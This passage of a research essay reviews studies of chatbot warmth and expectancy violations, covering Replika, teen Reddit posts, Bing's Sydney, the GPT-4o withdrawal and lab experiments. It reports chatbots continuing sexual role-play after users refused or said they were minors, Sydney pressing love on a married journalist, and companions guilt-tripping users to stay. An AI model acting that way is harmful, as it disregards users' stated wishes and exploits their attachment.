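Many of these people had said what they wanted. One reviewer chose the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but the chatbot flirted anyway. Another told the chatbot that they were in a relationship, and it answered that it would tie them up. A third was seven messages into a first conversation when the app offered blurred lingerie pictures, saying the companion had "missed" the reviewer. This reviewer found the offer funny, but many others called such offers a scam or a trick to exploit lonely people.

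Choosing romance did not always prevent the problem. One reviewer paid for the "romantic partner" setting, then complained that the chatbot assaulted them in role-play. This person presumably expected and wanted some intimacy, but not an assault. In 39 reviews, people who had hoped for a friend or a therapist were disappointed when the conversation turned sexual. Given Replika's marketing, they may well have expected a good deal of warmth.

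These complaints show a weakness in the notation A(w, e), which represents warmth as a single quantity that can exceed a forecast by a larger or smaller amount. A sexual advance differs from friendliness in type, not just amount. When someone predicts a kind word and gets a request for nude photos, it makes little sense to ask how far the request exceeded the forecast.

Earlier fondness for the chatbot didn't reliably make its advances welcome either. Twenty reviews came from people who said the app used to be better, and some of them had relied on it to listen when they had nobody else. Burgoon would expect this, since the advances were rarely ambiguous.

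The reviews can't show how often sexual messages repelled users, because Namvarpour and colleagues were studying complaints and excluded favourable reviews. The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and under 1% of all reviews that passed the length filter. Their monthly share of reviews peaked at 2.97% in December 2022. (The paper prints the year as 2023, but its data end in October 2023 and its timeline points to 2022.) The true figure could be higher, because the annotators checked the reviews that the language model flagged but, apart from a trial set of 500, did not check the rest. The length filter also removed the longest reviews, which probably contained the fullest accounts. The data leave out users who didn't write a review, whether they uninstalled the app in disgust or enjoyed the advances.

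### Teenagers whose chatbots did not stop

Users of persona chatbots often write the character's role themselves, which leaves a record of what they asked for. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities, filtered them by keyword, and had a language model judge which ones people aged 13 to 17 had probably written. One of the paper's seven themes, covering 801 posts, is chatbots that steer conversations towards romantic, sexual or stereotyped gender roles whatever the user intended.

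One user had set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Another told the chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue. A third said they were underage after a character began flirting, but it continued to use sexual language and touched the user's character against their wishes. Some users had to edit the chatbot's messages to end the scene. Choosing a role shows what someone wants rather than what they predict, but most people probably expect software to follow the role they have just given it.

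Some users welcomed romance when they were using it for their own purposes. One said that practising romantic conversations had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another had used such conversations to work out what they did and didn't want from a relationship, and valued a setting that felt safe and controlled.

Some messages are harder to classify as welcome or unwelcome. One user's character acted upset whenever the user was going to be away for a while. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, though they knew it wasn't real. A message like this may please someone a little, because it implies that they matter, and also make them feel obliged to stay, so classifying it only as favourable or unfavourable would miss part of its effect.

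The 801 posts do not show how common these experiences are, because the keywords favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse, and Reddit users are not typical teenagers. The researchers did not verify anyone's age. In a test on 1,000 posts, about one in twenty of the posts that the model labelled as relevant to teenagers were not relevant, and the model missed about a quarter of the relevant ones. The posts also include only what users chose to report, not the whole conversation.

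### Bing's declaration of love

The most famous unwanted declaration of love from a chatbot came in February 2023, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, spent about two hours talking with the chatbot that Microsoft was adding to Bing. It said its name was Sydney, told Roose that it loved him and kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it. When he said he was happily married, it insisted that he wasn't. Roose found the conversation deeply unsettling, and within days Microsoft limited how long users could chat.

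People expect links from a search engine, so a declaration of love was far warmer than Roose had reason to expect. It didn't charm him, which suggests that a large gap between expected and actual warmth isn't enough to create attraction. The declaration came from a product with no romantic purpose, contradicted what he had said about his own life, and continued after he had shown that he didn't want it. He was also a journalist testing the system's limits with questions about its hidden wishes, which gave him good reason to interpret the love as a malfunction.

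Lee and colleagues interviewed people who welcomed a similar surprise, when their assistants suddenly called them wife or husband. But those researchers had looked for people with AI companions, whereas the Replika researchers looked for complaints. Premise 2 therefore holds for only some users, and neither sample gives the proportion. To estimate it, researchers would have to expose a random group of users to the same unexpected intimacy and record everyone's reaction. In one randomised trial, people liked very strong relationship-seeking behaviour less than a moderate level, so more warmth is not always better even on average.

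### Replika's update of February 2023

Some Replika users reported its sexual messages as harassment, but for others such messages were part of a relationship they valued. On 3 February 2023 the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app gave minors access to sexually inappropriate content. Replika's operator, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. Namvarpour and colleagues found that complaints of harassment in the reviews then fell. But companions that had always flirted back now answered "let's change the subject", and many subscribers took this as a rejection.

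In expectancy violations theory, this was a negative violation, the worst of the four cases. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) measured the reaction in 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| Measure | Before 3 February | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
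| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with terms for mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts did not increase in the same way at that time of year in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the change. The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had labelled as sad. Sixty expressed sadness about changes to the companion, and 40 described losing it altogether.

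Users were upset partly as customers, because erotic role-play was a paid feature. After the update, about five times as many posts mentioned refunds as mentioned mental health problems. Positive posts also increased, but many of the "joyful" ones were jokes, irony or tips for getting round the filter. The mental health figures are based on a list of terms and are not diagnoses. Sixty-three posts is a small number for a community this upset, though moderators took the risk of suicide seriously enough to post links to prevention hotlines.

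In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues separated the loss of warmth from the loss of a paid sexual feature. They asked 320 users of various companion apps, most of whom didn't pay for a subscription, to imagine an update. Some read that their companion would behave as before, and others that it had become cold and was rejecting their attempts to spend time with it. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 8 in the first group and 51 in the second. The average for the cold companion was 39 when the company offered to restore the old version. However, participants were imagining the loss, and the description told them that their companion had rejected them, so they may have reported the feelings they thought suited the story.

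A further experiment suggests that users can mourn a chatbot even when it is as warm as before. The companion became more capable, but it was now also talking to more than 8,000 other people and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Expected mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 for no change and 21 for an upgrade that only improved the companion's grasp of language. For many users, the value of a companion's love seems to depend partly on how exclusive it is.

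Luka soon relented, and on 24 March 2023 it let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the old version, with erotic role-play restored. The Italian case took longer. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Italy fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025 and that the app was still unavailable there in September 2026.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI had offered GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, in ChatGPT since May 2024, and many users found it unusually warm. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored it as an option for paying customers. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* gave 13 February 2026 as the date for the final shutdown, and the model did leave ChatGPT that month.

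Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Shortly before the shutdown, Fortune (2026) reported that some users had already begun to rebuild their companions that way. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI planned to switch off the oldest developer version on 23 October but keep others. One campaigner was asking the company to release the model's weights so that people could run it themselves.

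The protest of August 2025 mixed grief with other complaints. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% said they depended on it for work. One person wrote of a named companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others were angry that OpenAI had taken away a choice they were paying for. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to make demands about users' rights, but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few very committed people could have written many of them. Japanese speakers also reacted, and Naito (2025) included their posts in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*.

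A later study by De Freitas and colleagues, which Boles describes, covers 54,861 Reddit posts and allows a comparison of the two withdrawals. In the 30 days after GPT-5 arrived, the share of negative posts in ChatGPT communities rose from 20% to 33%. By the same method, the share rose from 13% to 38% after Replika's update. The daily averages in the earlier Replika study imply a rise from about 25% to 38%, so the size of the jump depends a good deal on how researchers classify posts. Among posts about an attachment-related loss, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

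Burgoon's theory offers one explanation for the difference. Coldness should hurt less when people expect it, and OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika's update came without warning. But people use Replika mainly for close relationships and ChatGPT mainly for other things, which would produce the same pattern. Some people in the ChatGPT communities also hadn't expected the loss. In some of the posts that Lai collected, they complained that they had been given no notice and no chance to say goodbye.

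OpenAI later said it had built GPT-4o's "warmth" into newer models. Four people with AI companions told Semafor, in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, that some users were mourning anyway because the newer models communicate differently. These users seem to have expected a particular manner, not just kindness. Many people also distinguish the companion from the company behind it, according to *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, so they can believe that the character they knew still exists somewhere behind the new version.

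### Grief and how the bond began

Grief at withdrawal is good evidence that users had come to value a chatbot's warmth. A survey by De Freitas and colleagues also supports this. In it, 101 Replika users rated themselves closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120, asked to imagine losing various things for good, expected to mourn Replika (64 out of 100) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47), app, car or game character. Both groups came from Replika's online communities, which probably attract the most devoted users.

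The grief also suggests that users had come to expect the warmth. In *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, 姜 (2026) describes Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and had an AI lover called Ai Rui. On 15 July 2026, new Chinese rules on human-like AI services took effect, including a ban on virtual partners for minors, and at least two large platforms removed user-created characters. Cheng Yu is an adult, but she lost Ai Rui too. A month later she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and hardly noticed. Before July she would have sent Ai Rui a photo of the cut and waited for a tender reply, which 姜 describes as only to be expected. She knew the shutdown date in advance but had never thought seriously about the parting. She badly missed Ai Rui's kindness, which by then was a positive confirmation in Burgoon's terms.

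None of this reveals how such bonds began. Grief would count as evidence that surprise had created them only if it were more likely after a surprising start than after an unsurprising one, that is, if

P(grief | surprising start) > P(grief | unsurprising start).

Researchers can't estimate either probability from the posts about Replika and GPT-4o. A user might grieve when a chatbot stopped being affectionate, whether it had suddenly called her its wife or she had downloaded Replika for love, got what the advertisements promised and talked to it every night for two years. If anything, long and predictable warmth seems the more obvious source of grief, because people have time to build their days around it.

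Researchers could test the inequality by recording new users' expectations before the first conversation and following them until an update made their companions colder. They would need to compare users who had received equally warm messages but differed in whether they had expected that warmth.

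## Whether surprise adds to the effect of warmth

Premise 3 claims that warmth attracts people more when it surprises them. Researchers can test this by changing how much warmth people expect before a first conversation, keeping the chatbot's messages the same, and asking afterwards how much people like the chatbot. Several experiments come close to this test, but most of them changed what people expected of a chatbot's ability, and very few changed how much affection people expected.

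### Separating surprise from warmth

An equation helps to show why expectations have to vary. Let L be how much a user likes a chatbot, W the warmth it shows and E the warmth she expected, with W and E on the same scale. Then

L = a + bW + c(W − E).

The constant a is a baseline. Each point of warmth adds b points of liking whether or not she expected it, and each point by which the warmth exceeds her forecast adds another c points. If b and c are both positive, the equation ranks the four cases in the same order as Burgoon's theory does.

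Suppose that b is 0.5, c is 0.2 and the user expects a warmth of 2. If the chatbot's actual warmth goes up from 2 to 6, her liking rises by 2.8 points. Warmth in its own right accounts for 2.0 of these (4 × 0.5) and surprise for the other 0.8 (4 × 0.2). A researcher would see only the total, however, and rearranging the equation shows why the total is not enough:

L = a + (b + c)W − cE.

An experiment that varies warmth (W) but not expectations (E) can only estimate the sum b + c, which is 0.7 here. Other values of b and c give the same sum, including some where surprise has no effect or reduces liking. The effect of surprise, c, appears separately only in the last term. If c is positive, people who expected less warmth should like the chatbot more at the same level of warmth.

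The table compares three versions of the equation. Each figure is the gain in liking compared with someone who expected a warmth of 2 and got it.

| | b = 0.5, c = 0.2 | b = 0.7, c = 0 | b = 0.9, c = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected 2, received 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Expected 6, received 6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The first row is the usual experiment on warm chatbots, which can't distinguish between the three versions. The experiment in the second row can, but only if the researcher finds people who expected a warmth of 6 or leads people to expect it.

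Real reactions are unlikely to be this simple. A more realistic equation would need at least two values of c, one for pleasant surprises and one for unpleasant ones, and E would still have to vary.

### Experiments that change only the chatbot

Even a large, carefully designed experiment can leave this problem unsolved. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 from each of six countries. It crossed the chatbot's design and appearance with its social behaviour, which ranged from a factual, task-oriented tone to one with empathy, warmth and friendly follow-up questions. Neither factor varied what participants were told to expect from the chatbot, so the experiment can estimate the overall effect of sociable behaviour but not how much of that effect comes from surprise.

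The overall effect can be negative. In the American part of *CompanionSim* (2026), 628 participants found chatbots less likable when the chatbots had been prompted to show companionship behaviours, so b + c in the equation was negative. Participants may have disliked these behaviours in general, or only because they seemed out of place in a chatbot they had just met. The second explanation may not apply to someone who has downloaded a companion app and is looking forward to the affection.

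Researchers may also create less contrast between warm and neutral chatbots than they intend. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied how people use chatbots to search for information. On average, participants rated the deliberately warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, which is still on the warm side of the scale. If people now find ordinary chatbots fairly warm, they probably also expect some warmth, so adding a few kind phrases may not surprise them.

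Another approach is to ask participants how surprised they were. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) had people imagine asking an AI representative for help with an online order or a website. For some, the representative also made relational talk, which is friendly conversation unrelated to the task. Relational talk lowered satisfaction, and the researchers tested whether it did so by first violating expectations and then making the exchange feel awkward.

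That sequence is plausible, and unexpected friendliness can be unwelcome in a shop. But the researchers varied how the AI representative talked and only measured how surprised people were. People who found a message awkward may have rated it as unexpected for that reason, so the awkwardness could have come first. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to tell some people in advance that the AI representative was chatty.

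Records of real use have the same gap. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates exchanged with the chatbot over more than a year. They sorted the patterns that predicted continued use into Burgoon's four cases. An apology from the chatbot was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. They propose that students find it rewarding when the chatbot admits a mistake and corrects it, and that they don't get this reward when its first answer is correct.

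If they are right, a pleasant surprise can directly follow an unpleasant one. But the logs don't record what any student expected. Students who bother to tell ChatGPT that it is wrong may also be the ones who were going to keep using it anyway, in which case an apology would indicate their persistence without causing it.

### When high expectations raise ratings

Assimilation, as psychologists call it, is the opposite of Burgoon's prediction, rather than the alternative considered so far, that surprise makes no difference. People who expect warmth may notice it more, interpret ambiguous remarks generously and give higher ratings than people who expected coldness. In the equation, c would be negative. Burgoon's theory needs the pattern called contrast, in which people judge an experience by how far it departs from their expectations.

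Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the two predictions against each other. They told participants that a travel-booking bot was "modeled after" a particular kind of character. Earlier ratings had given them one character for each combination of warmth and competence:

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
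| Low warmth | Inexperienced teenager | Shrewd travel executive |
| High warmth | Toddler | Trained professional travel assistant |

A fifth group read no description. Participants then planned a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris with what they were told was a bot. They were actually typing to one of five customer-support workers, who didn't know which description the participant had read and had instructions to keep their answers emotionally neutral. After the researchers removed 13 people who suspected a human, the first experiment had 140 participants, about 28 in each group.

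For competence, the results were consistent with a contrast effect. People who had read a low-competence description expected a clumsy toddler or teenager and got a trained professional. They were more willing to use the service again than people who had read a high-competence description (4.25 versus 3.42 on a five-point scale).

The results for warmth went the other way.

| | Description low in warmth | Description high in warmth |
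|---|---|---|
| Warmth expected beforehand | 2.71 | 3.53 |
| Warmth perceived afterwards | 3.50 | 3.64 |
| Desire to cooperate with the bot | 3.85 | 4.23 |
| Words per conversation | 82 | 101 |

This is one of the few comparisons in which people expected different levels of warmth but met the same level. People who expected a cold bot found it about 0.8 points warmer than they had predicted, whereas those who expected a warm one got almost exactly what they had predicted. The second group was more inclined to cooperate with the bot and spent about four minutes longer talking to it, although Burgoon's ranking implies that the first group should have been keener. The two groups did not differ reliably in their willingness to use the service again, so the evidence for assimilation is partial, but it is still evidence against a bonus for unexpected warmth.

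This evidence counts less against premise 3 if the descriptions did more than change people's forecasts, and they probably did. "Shrewd" suggests somebody who might take advantage of a customer, which is a reason not to cooperate even if the conversation is pleasant. "Toddler" suggests somebody who needs help, and one of the two questions about cooperation was how likely participants would be to help the AI.

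The size of the competence effect also suggests that lower expectations were not its only cause. The low-competence descriptions reduced expected usability by 0.69 points and raised willingness to use the service by 0.83. If lower expectations explained the whole effect, each one-point drop in expected usability would have raised willingness by 1.2 points, which is hard to believe. In a second experiment with five descriptions of increasing competence, only "toddler" did clearly better than the rest. Khadpe and colleagues take this to mean that only very large surprises bring much benefit, but it could also mean that people found the idea of a toddler booking flights amusing.

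The bot's replies were also neutral in tone, and nobody received any affection. Khadpe and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the system's real warmth and test extremely warm or extremely cold descriptions of it.

Assimilation and contrast can also happen together. Suppose that the warmth a user perceives lies somewhere between what the chatbot wrote and what she expected, so that her perception is W + k(E − W), where k is between 0 and 1. With perceived warmth in place of actual warmth in the term bW, the equation becomes

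L = a + bW + (c − bk)(W − E).

An experiment that varies expectations therefore measures only the net effect of the two processes, c − bk. If b is 0.5, c is 0.2 and k is 0.4, the two effects cancel out, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that expectations don't matter.

This may explain why Khadpe and colleagues got different results for competence and warmth. People can easily check whether a hotel has wifi and fits their dates, so they are unlikely to see competence that isn't there, and k should be small. The friendliness of a neutral sentence is much more open to interpretation. Burgoon's account of ambiguous acts allows for something like this. A description that makes a chatbot sound lovable raises the user's expectations, which leaves less room for surprise. But it also raises the chatbot's reward valence, which makes its ambiguous messages seem kinder. The user with the broken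 boiler might have been more touched by "I've been thinking about you all day" if she had already believed that her chatbot was caring.

### Burgoon's experiment with embodied agents

The most favourable result for the theory comes from the 2016 experiment by Burgoon and colleagues. Participants made decisions with either another person or an embodied agent, a computer character designed to communicate somewhat like a person. The researchers used several interfaces so that some agents would match what people expected of such a partner and others would not.

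Agents that people found unexpected but pleasing had the highest task attraction of any partner, humans included, even though people usually prefer human partners. Participants also felt more connected to agents they judged favourably than to those they judged unfavourably, felt better understood by them and thought them more dependable.

However, an unexpectedly bad agent did not do worse than one people had expected to be bad, contrary to the other half of the prediction. In the equation, c was positive for pleasant surprises and about zero for unpleasant ones. This is the reverse of the pattern among people, where the effects of unpleasant surprises are better established.

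Even the successful half doesn't isolate the effect of surprise. The pleasing unexpected agents and the pleasing expected ones were different interfaces, so they may have differed in voice, appearance or ease of use as well as in how expected they were. An agent also counted as a positive violation only if people evaluated it favourably, and such an agent will tend to get favourable ratings on other measures, such as whether it would make a good partner for a task. Introducing the same agent to two groups with different expectations would have been a cleaner test.

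The experiment also provides little evidence about affection, because the agents' job was to help with a decision. Premise 3 needs evidence about social attraction, which may be low even when task attraction is high. The woman with the boiler might rate both her plumber and a chatbot that writes a firm letter to her landlord highly for task attraction, without wanting to tell either of them about her day.

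### Watching a chatbot sell shoes

Lew and Walther (2022), in *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, measured both kinds of attraction after a pilot survey of what people expect. In the pilot, 97 Americans imagined chatting online with a salesperson and with a chatbot on a shopping site. They rated how far they expected each to treat them as individuals and respond to what they had said. On a scale from 1 to 7, the salesperson scored 5.76 and the chatbot 4.26. They also expected the chatbot to give more canned replies and to respond slightly faster.

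For the main study, another 258 Americans watched a chat on the website of a fictional shoe shop. A customer said his company had transferred him to Singapore and he was having trouble finding shoes in size 10E. The representative, Ro, answered after either 8 or 40 seconds. In the more responsive version, Ro mentioned Singapore, the size 10E and the customer's disappointment. In the less responsive one, Ro said that sizes vary between countries and suggested contacting the local team. Some participants had read that Ro was an employee, and others had read that Ro was a chatbot.

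Lew and Walther found that telling people Ro was a chatbot did not change how they reacted to Ro's speed or responsiveness, on any of the study's measures of credibility and attraction. If surprise mattered, a responsive chatbot should have made a better impression than an equally responsive human, because people expect less of a chatbot. A slow chatbot should also have made a worse impression than an equally slow human.

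| | Social attraction | Task attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, more responsive | 4.48 | 5.19 |
| Slow, more responsive | 3.40 | 3.79 |
| Fast, less responsive | 3.56 | 3.89 |
| Slow, less responsive | 3.19 | 3.72 |
| All versions with a human Ro | 4.06 | 4.24 |
| All versions with a chatbot Ro | 3.30 | 4.09 |

The last two rows show why a result for task attraction doesn't carry over to affection. People thought the chatbot was about as capable of doing the task as the human, but they were much less inclined to see it as a potential friend, even though both had sent identical messages. Lew and Walther suggest that people judge a chatbot's usefulness by what it does, but also consider that it isn't human when judging it as a potential friend.

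Lew and Walther conclude that their results don't support the expectancy violations account, but they acknowledge weaknesses in the test. They measured expectations only in the pilot, because asking the main participants might have drawn attention to Ro's identity, so they can't be sure that the responsive chatbot surprised anyone. The participants were also watching somebody else's conversation. An observer can judge whether Ro is paying attention, but it is probably hard to be charmed by kindness towards a stranger. The customer left without shoes, and a shop assistant has little power to reward or punish the person watching, so Ro's reward valence was probably low in every version.

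Surprise could also affect liking without producing the interaction they looked for. In the equation, E has its own term, so a low forecast adds the same amount to liking at every level of responsiveness. Chatbots would then have a general advantage, with a responsive chatbot pleasing people more than a responsive human and an unresponsive chatbot disappointing them less than an unresponsive human. An interaction would appear only if the effect of surprise varied with responsiveness, for example if people reacted to good surprises but not to bad ones.

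Chatbots scored 0.76 points lower than humans on social attraction overall, but that figure combines any effect of surprise with a preference for human friends, which people may have for other reasons. If each point of surprise added 0.2 points of attraction (c = 0.2), chatbots would gain 0.3 points from the 1.5-point gap in expected responsiveness. A preference for humans of 1.06 points would then produce the difference that Lew and Walther found. Their data can neither support nor rule out this explanation, because telling people that a partner is an AI changes much more than how responsive they expect it to be.

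### The expert that disappointed

A label that calls a chatbot an expert has an advantage here, because participants know throughout that they are dealing with a machine. Rheu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*, used such a label in a laboratory experiment with a chatbot that offered social support. They described it to some participants as an expert and to others as a non-expert. The chatbot then gave either feedback that responded to what the participant had said or generic feedback that would have suited anybody. This produced all four of Burgoon's cases:

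| | Responsive feedback | Generic feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a non-expert | Positive violation | Negative confirmation |
| Labelled an expert | Positive confirmation | Negative violation |

Responsive feedback improved people's opinion of the chatbot and made them feel emotionally validated, whether the chatbot was labelled an expert or a non-expert. Participants who got generic feedback from the supposed expert thought less of the chatbot, and felt less validated, than those who got the same feedback from a non-expert.

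The expert label therefore made disappointment worse, as the theory predicts. For premise 3 to hold, good listening would also have to please people more when it came from a supposed non-expert, but Rheu and colleagues do not report this effect among their main findings. Responsiveness alone seems to have been enough to please people.

Burgoon's embodied agents gained from pleasant surprises and lost nothing extra from unpleasant ones, while the support chatbot showed roughly the opposite. Any explanation for this difference is a guess. People who are upset may take a let-down more personally than people working on a puzzle, but the two experiments also differed in the kind of machine, how the researchers set expectations and which ratings they collected.

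The experiment resembles companionship more than a shoe shop does, because the participants were looking for comfort. Responsive feedback is also part of what people mean by warmth, since it is hard to feel cared for by someone who isn't listening. But the label concerned expertise, and people can expect great skill from a therapist without expecting affection. Calling a chatbot an expert therefore doesn't tell them how much affection to expect from it.

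### The same chatbot under two names

The closest recent test concerns empathy, which is nearer to warmth than expertise is. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, had people describe a bad encounter with another person, such as a rude remark, and then receive support in a live chat. In two of their experiments, every participant talked to the same GPT-4o chatbot, but some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a trained person at a support hotline.

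In the first of the two experiments, 499 participants expected AI in general to have much less capacity for empathy than people, rating AI 2.77 and people 6.18 on a seven-point scale. After the chat, they rated the support they had received from 0 (less empathetic than expected) to 100 (more empathetic than expected), with 50 meaning as expected. The average was 71.9 when the chat partner was labelled as AI and 65.5 when it was labelled as a person.

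The difference is in the direction that premise 1 requires, but it is small given how far apart the expectations were. The hotline worker also comfortably exceeded expectations, even though they were near the top of the scale. One reason may be that people's views of humans in general don't predict well what they expect from a stranger at a hotline.

In the second experiment, with 294 people, Raveendhran and Foulk also asked participants how much they could count on this kind of support to feel better after bad encounters. The supposed AI scored 3.00 and the supposed person 2.59. Both groups used the same chatbot, so the difference is consistent with a positive c. The feeling that the support had been more empathetic than expected statistically mediated part of the difference.

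There were two other routes, however. Participants also thought the AI more able to help them with future problems, and they felt freer to express negative emotions to it. In an analysis that included all three routes, the one through exceeded expectations remained significant but was the weakest, and the one through future help was several times as large. Surprise aside, people have a good reason to count on an AI for future help, because it is available at three in the morning and a particular hotline worker may not be.

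Some participants may also have doubted that the hotline worker was human, since GPT-4o produces long, polished replies very quickly. Participants who suspected a trick would rate the supposed person lower, which would make the AI look better by comparison. Raveendhran and Foulk did not exclude anyone from this experiment, so any such ratings remained in the results.

The researchers then compared the chatbot with real people in an experiment with 401 participants. The AI again benefited somewhat from exceeding people's low expectations, but the advantage was too small to show up in the overall ratings. People did not rate its support as significantly more or less effective than human support.

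All of these ratings concern whether the support worked. Someone may be surprised by how well a chatbot calmed her down and still not want to be its friend. The experiments also did not vary the chatbot's warmth, so they can't show whether an unexpectedly cold reply would have had the opposite effect. Raveendhran and Foulk add that their results depend on people's current low expectations of AI and may change as people gain experience with it.

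### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary both how much affection people expect from a chatbot and how much they get, and then measure social attraction. Le Poire and Yoshimura ran the equivalent experiment with human partners in 1999, and their result is still the best evidence for premise 3. The evidence from machines is mixed even for competence and responsiveness. For warmth, Khadpe and colleagues made the nearest comparison, and their result leans towards assimilation. The higher empathy ratings that Shi and colleagues got from people who had asked for an AI also lean that way, although those people already had high expectations.

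The missing experiment would not be hard to design. New users would read a description of a chatbot as either brisk and practical or affectionate, say how warm they expected it to be, and then talk for a while to a chatbot that was in fact one or the other. The descriptions would have to be equally appealing in other respects, so "shrewd executive" and "toddler" would be unsuitable. Participants would need to have the conversations themselves and talk about their own lives.

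A study testing whether surprise adds to the effect of warmth would have to be large. Suppose that the descriptions move expected warmth by one point on a seven-point scale and that c is 0.2, as in the earlier example. Surprise would then add 0.2 points to liking. Individual ratings of social attraction in Lew and Walther's study had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the effect would be small compared with the ordinary differences between people. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 770 people in each of the two groups who received warm messages. Lew and Walther had 258 people in all, and Khadpe and colleagues had about 28 for each description. Studies of that size can easily miss a modest effect of surprise, and they are likely to overestimate any effect they do find.

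If assimilation is stronger than contrast, a notice telling new users how affectionate a chatbot will be could backfire by making them like it more. They would look for tenderness and find it in more of what the chatbot writes. The notice might also bring in more users. In a third experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, 80 people who only read the descriptions were more interested in trying the bots that sounded warm.

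## How a chatbot's self-disclosure creates closeness

The message that pleased the woman with the broken boiler might have moved her even if she had predicted every word. The question about her sister's operation implied that the chatbot had kept track of what she told it, and the line about thinking of her all day was phrased as a personal disclosure. Both kinds of remark create closeness between people. If they also do so when they come from a chatbot, surprise may explain little of her reaction.

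### Three ordinary explanations

One explanation is reciprocity. When somebody tells us something personal, we tend to answer with something about as personal, and the exchange deepens. Machines can start this process too. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to an experiment from 2000, in which people told a computer more about themselves after it had produced statements about itself. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes a later three-week study that compared no, low and high self-disclosure by a chatbot. The chatbot's disclosures encouraged users to disclose more and increased the intimacy they perceived.

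Feeling understood also creates closeness. According to the intimacy process model, a standard account of how people grow close, disclosure builds intimacy only if the listener's response leaves the speaker feeling understood, validated and cared for. Psychologists call this perceived responsiveness. A machine can produce it without having a personality. ELIZA, a program from 1966, did little more than rephrase what people typed, yet some users felt that it understood them and asked for time alone with it.

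People also like those who resemble them in interests, opinions or temperament, and a language model can imitate almost any temperament on request. The three explanations overlap in practice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect what users share, compares responsive chatbots that mirror a user's traits to "openers", a psychologists' term for people whose attentiveness leads others to confide in them.

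These effects predate modern language models. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had people talk about themselves to a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. Talking about emotions helped them about equally in both cases. The ordinary explanations fit this result better than surprise does, because people presumably expected less from the chatbot and should then have been more impressed by it.

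### An exchange with fictional students

The most detailed recent evidence on disclosure comes from Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They ran two randomised studies with 492 students at German universities between March and June 2024. Participants followed the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same series of increasingly personal questions. Each participant spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with a partner of the same gender.

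The researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand, although the conversation looked live. For the human partners, they picked three men and three women at random from 20 people who had answered the questions in laboratory sessions. For the AI partners, they asked PaLM 2, a Google model, to invent six typical students aged 25 and answer as each of them. The one-sentence prompt did not ask for warmth or openness. Participants sometimes had to wait a few seconds for a reply, as if the partner were still typing.

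Participants first learned the partner's name, age, home town and subject, and rated how close they felt to them. They then answered eight questions and read the partner's answer to each. The deep-talk version covered topics such as their most treasured memory and what they valued most in a friendship, while the other version used small-talk questions. Afterwards participants rated their closeness again by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

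In the first study, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. After deep talk, those who had read the model's answers rated their closeness at 4.48 on average, compared with 3.85 for those who had read people's answers. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, and the source of the answers accounted for about 3% of the variation in closeness. After small talk, those who had read people's answers felt closer (4.33 compared with 3.82), but the difference was not statistically significant. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people's answers would create more closeness than the model's, especially in deep talk.

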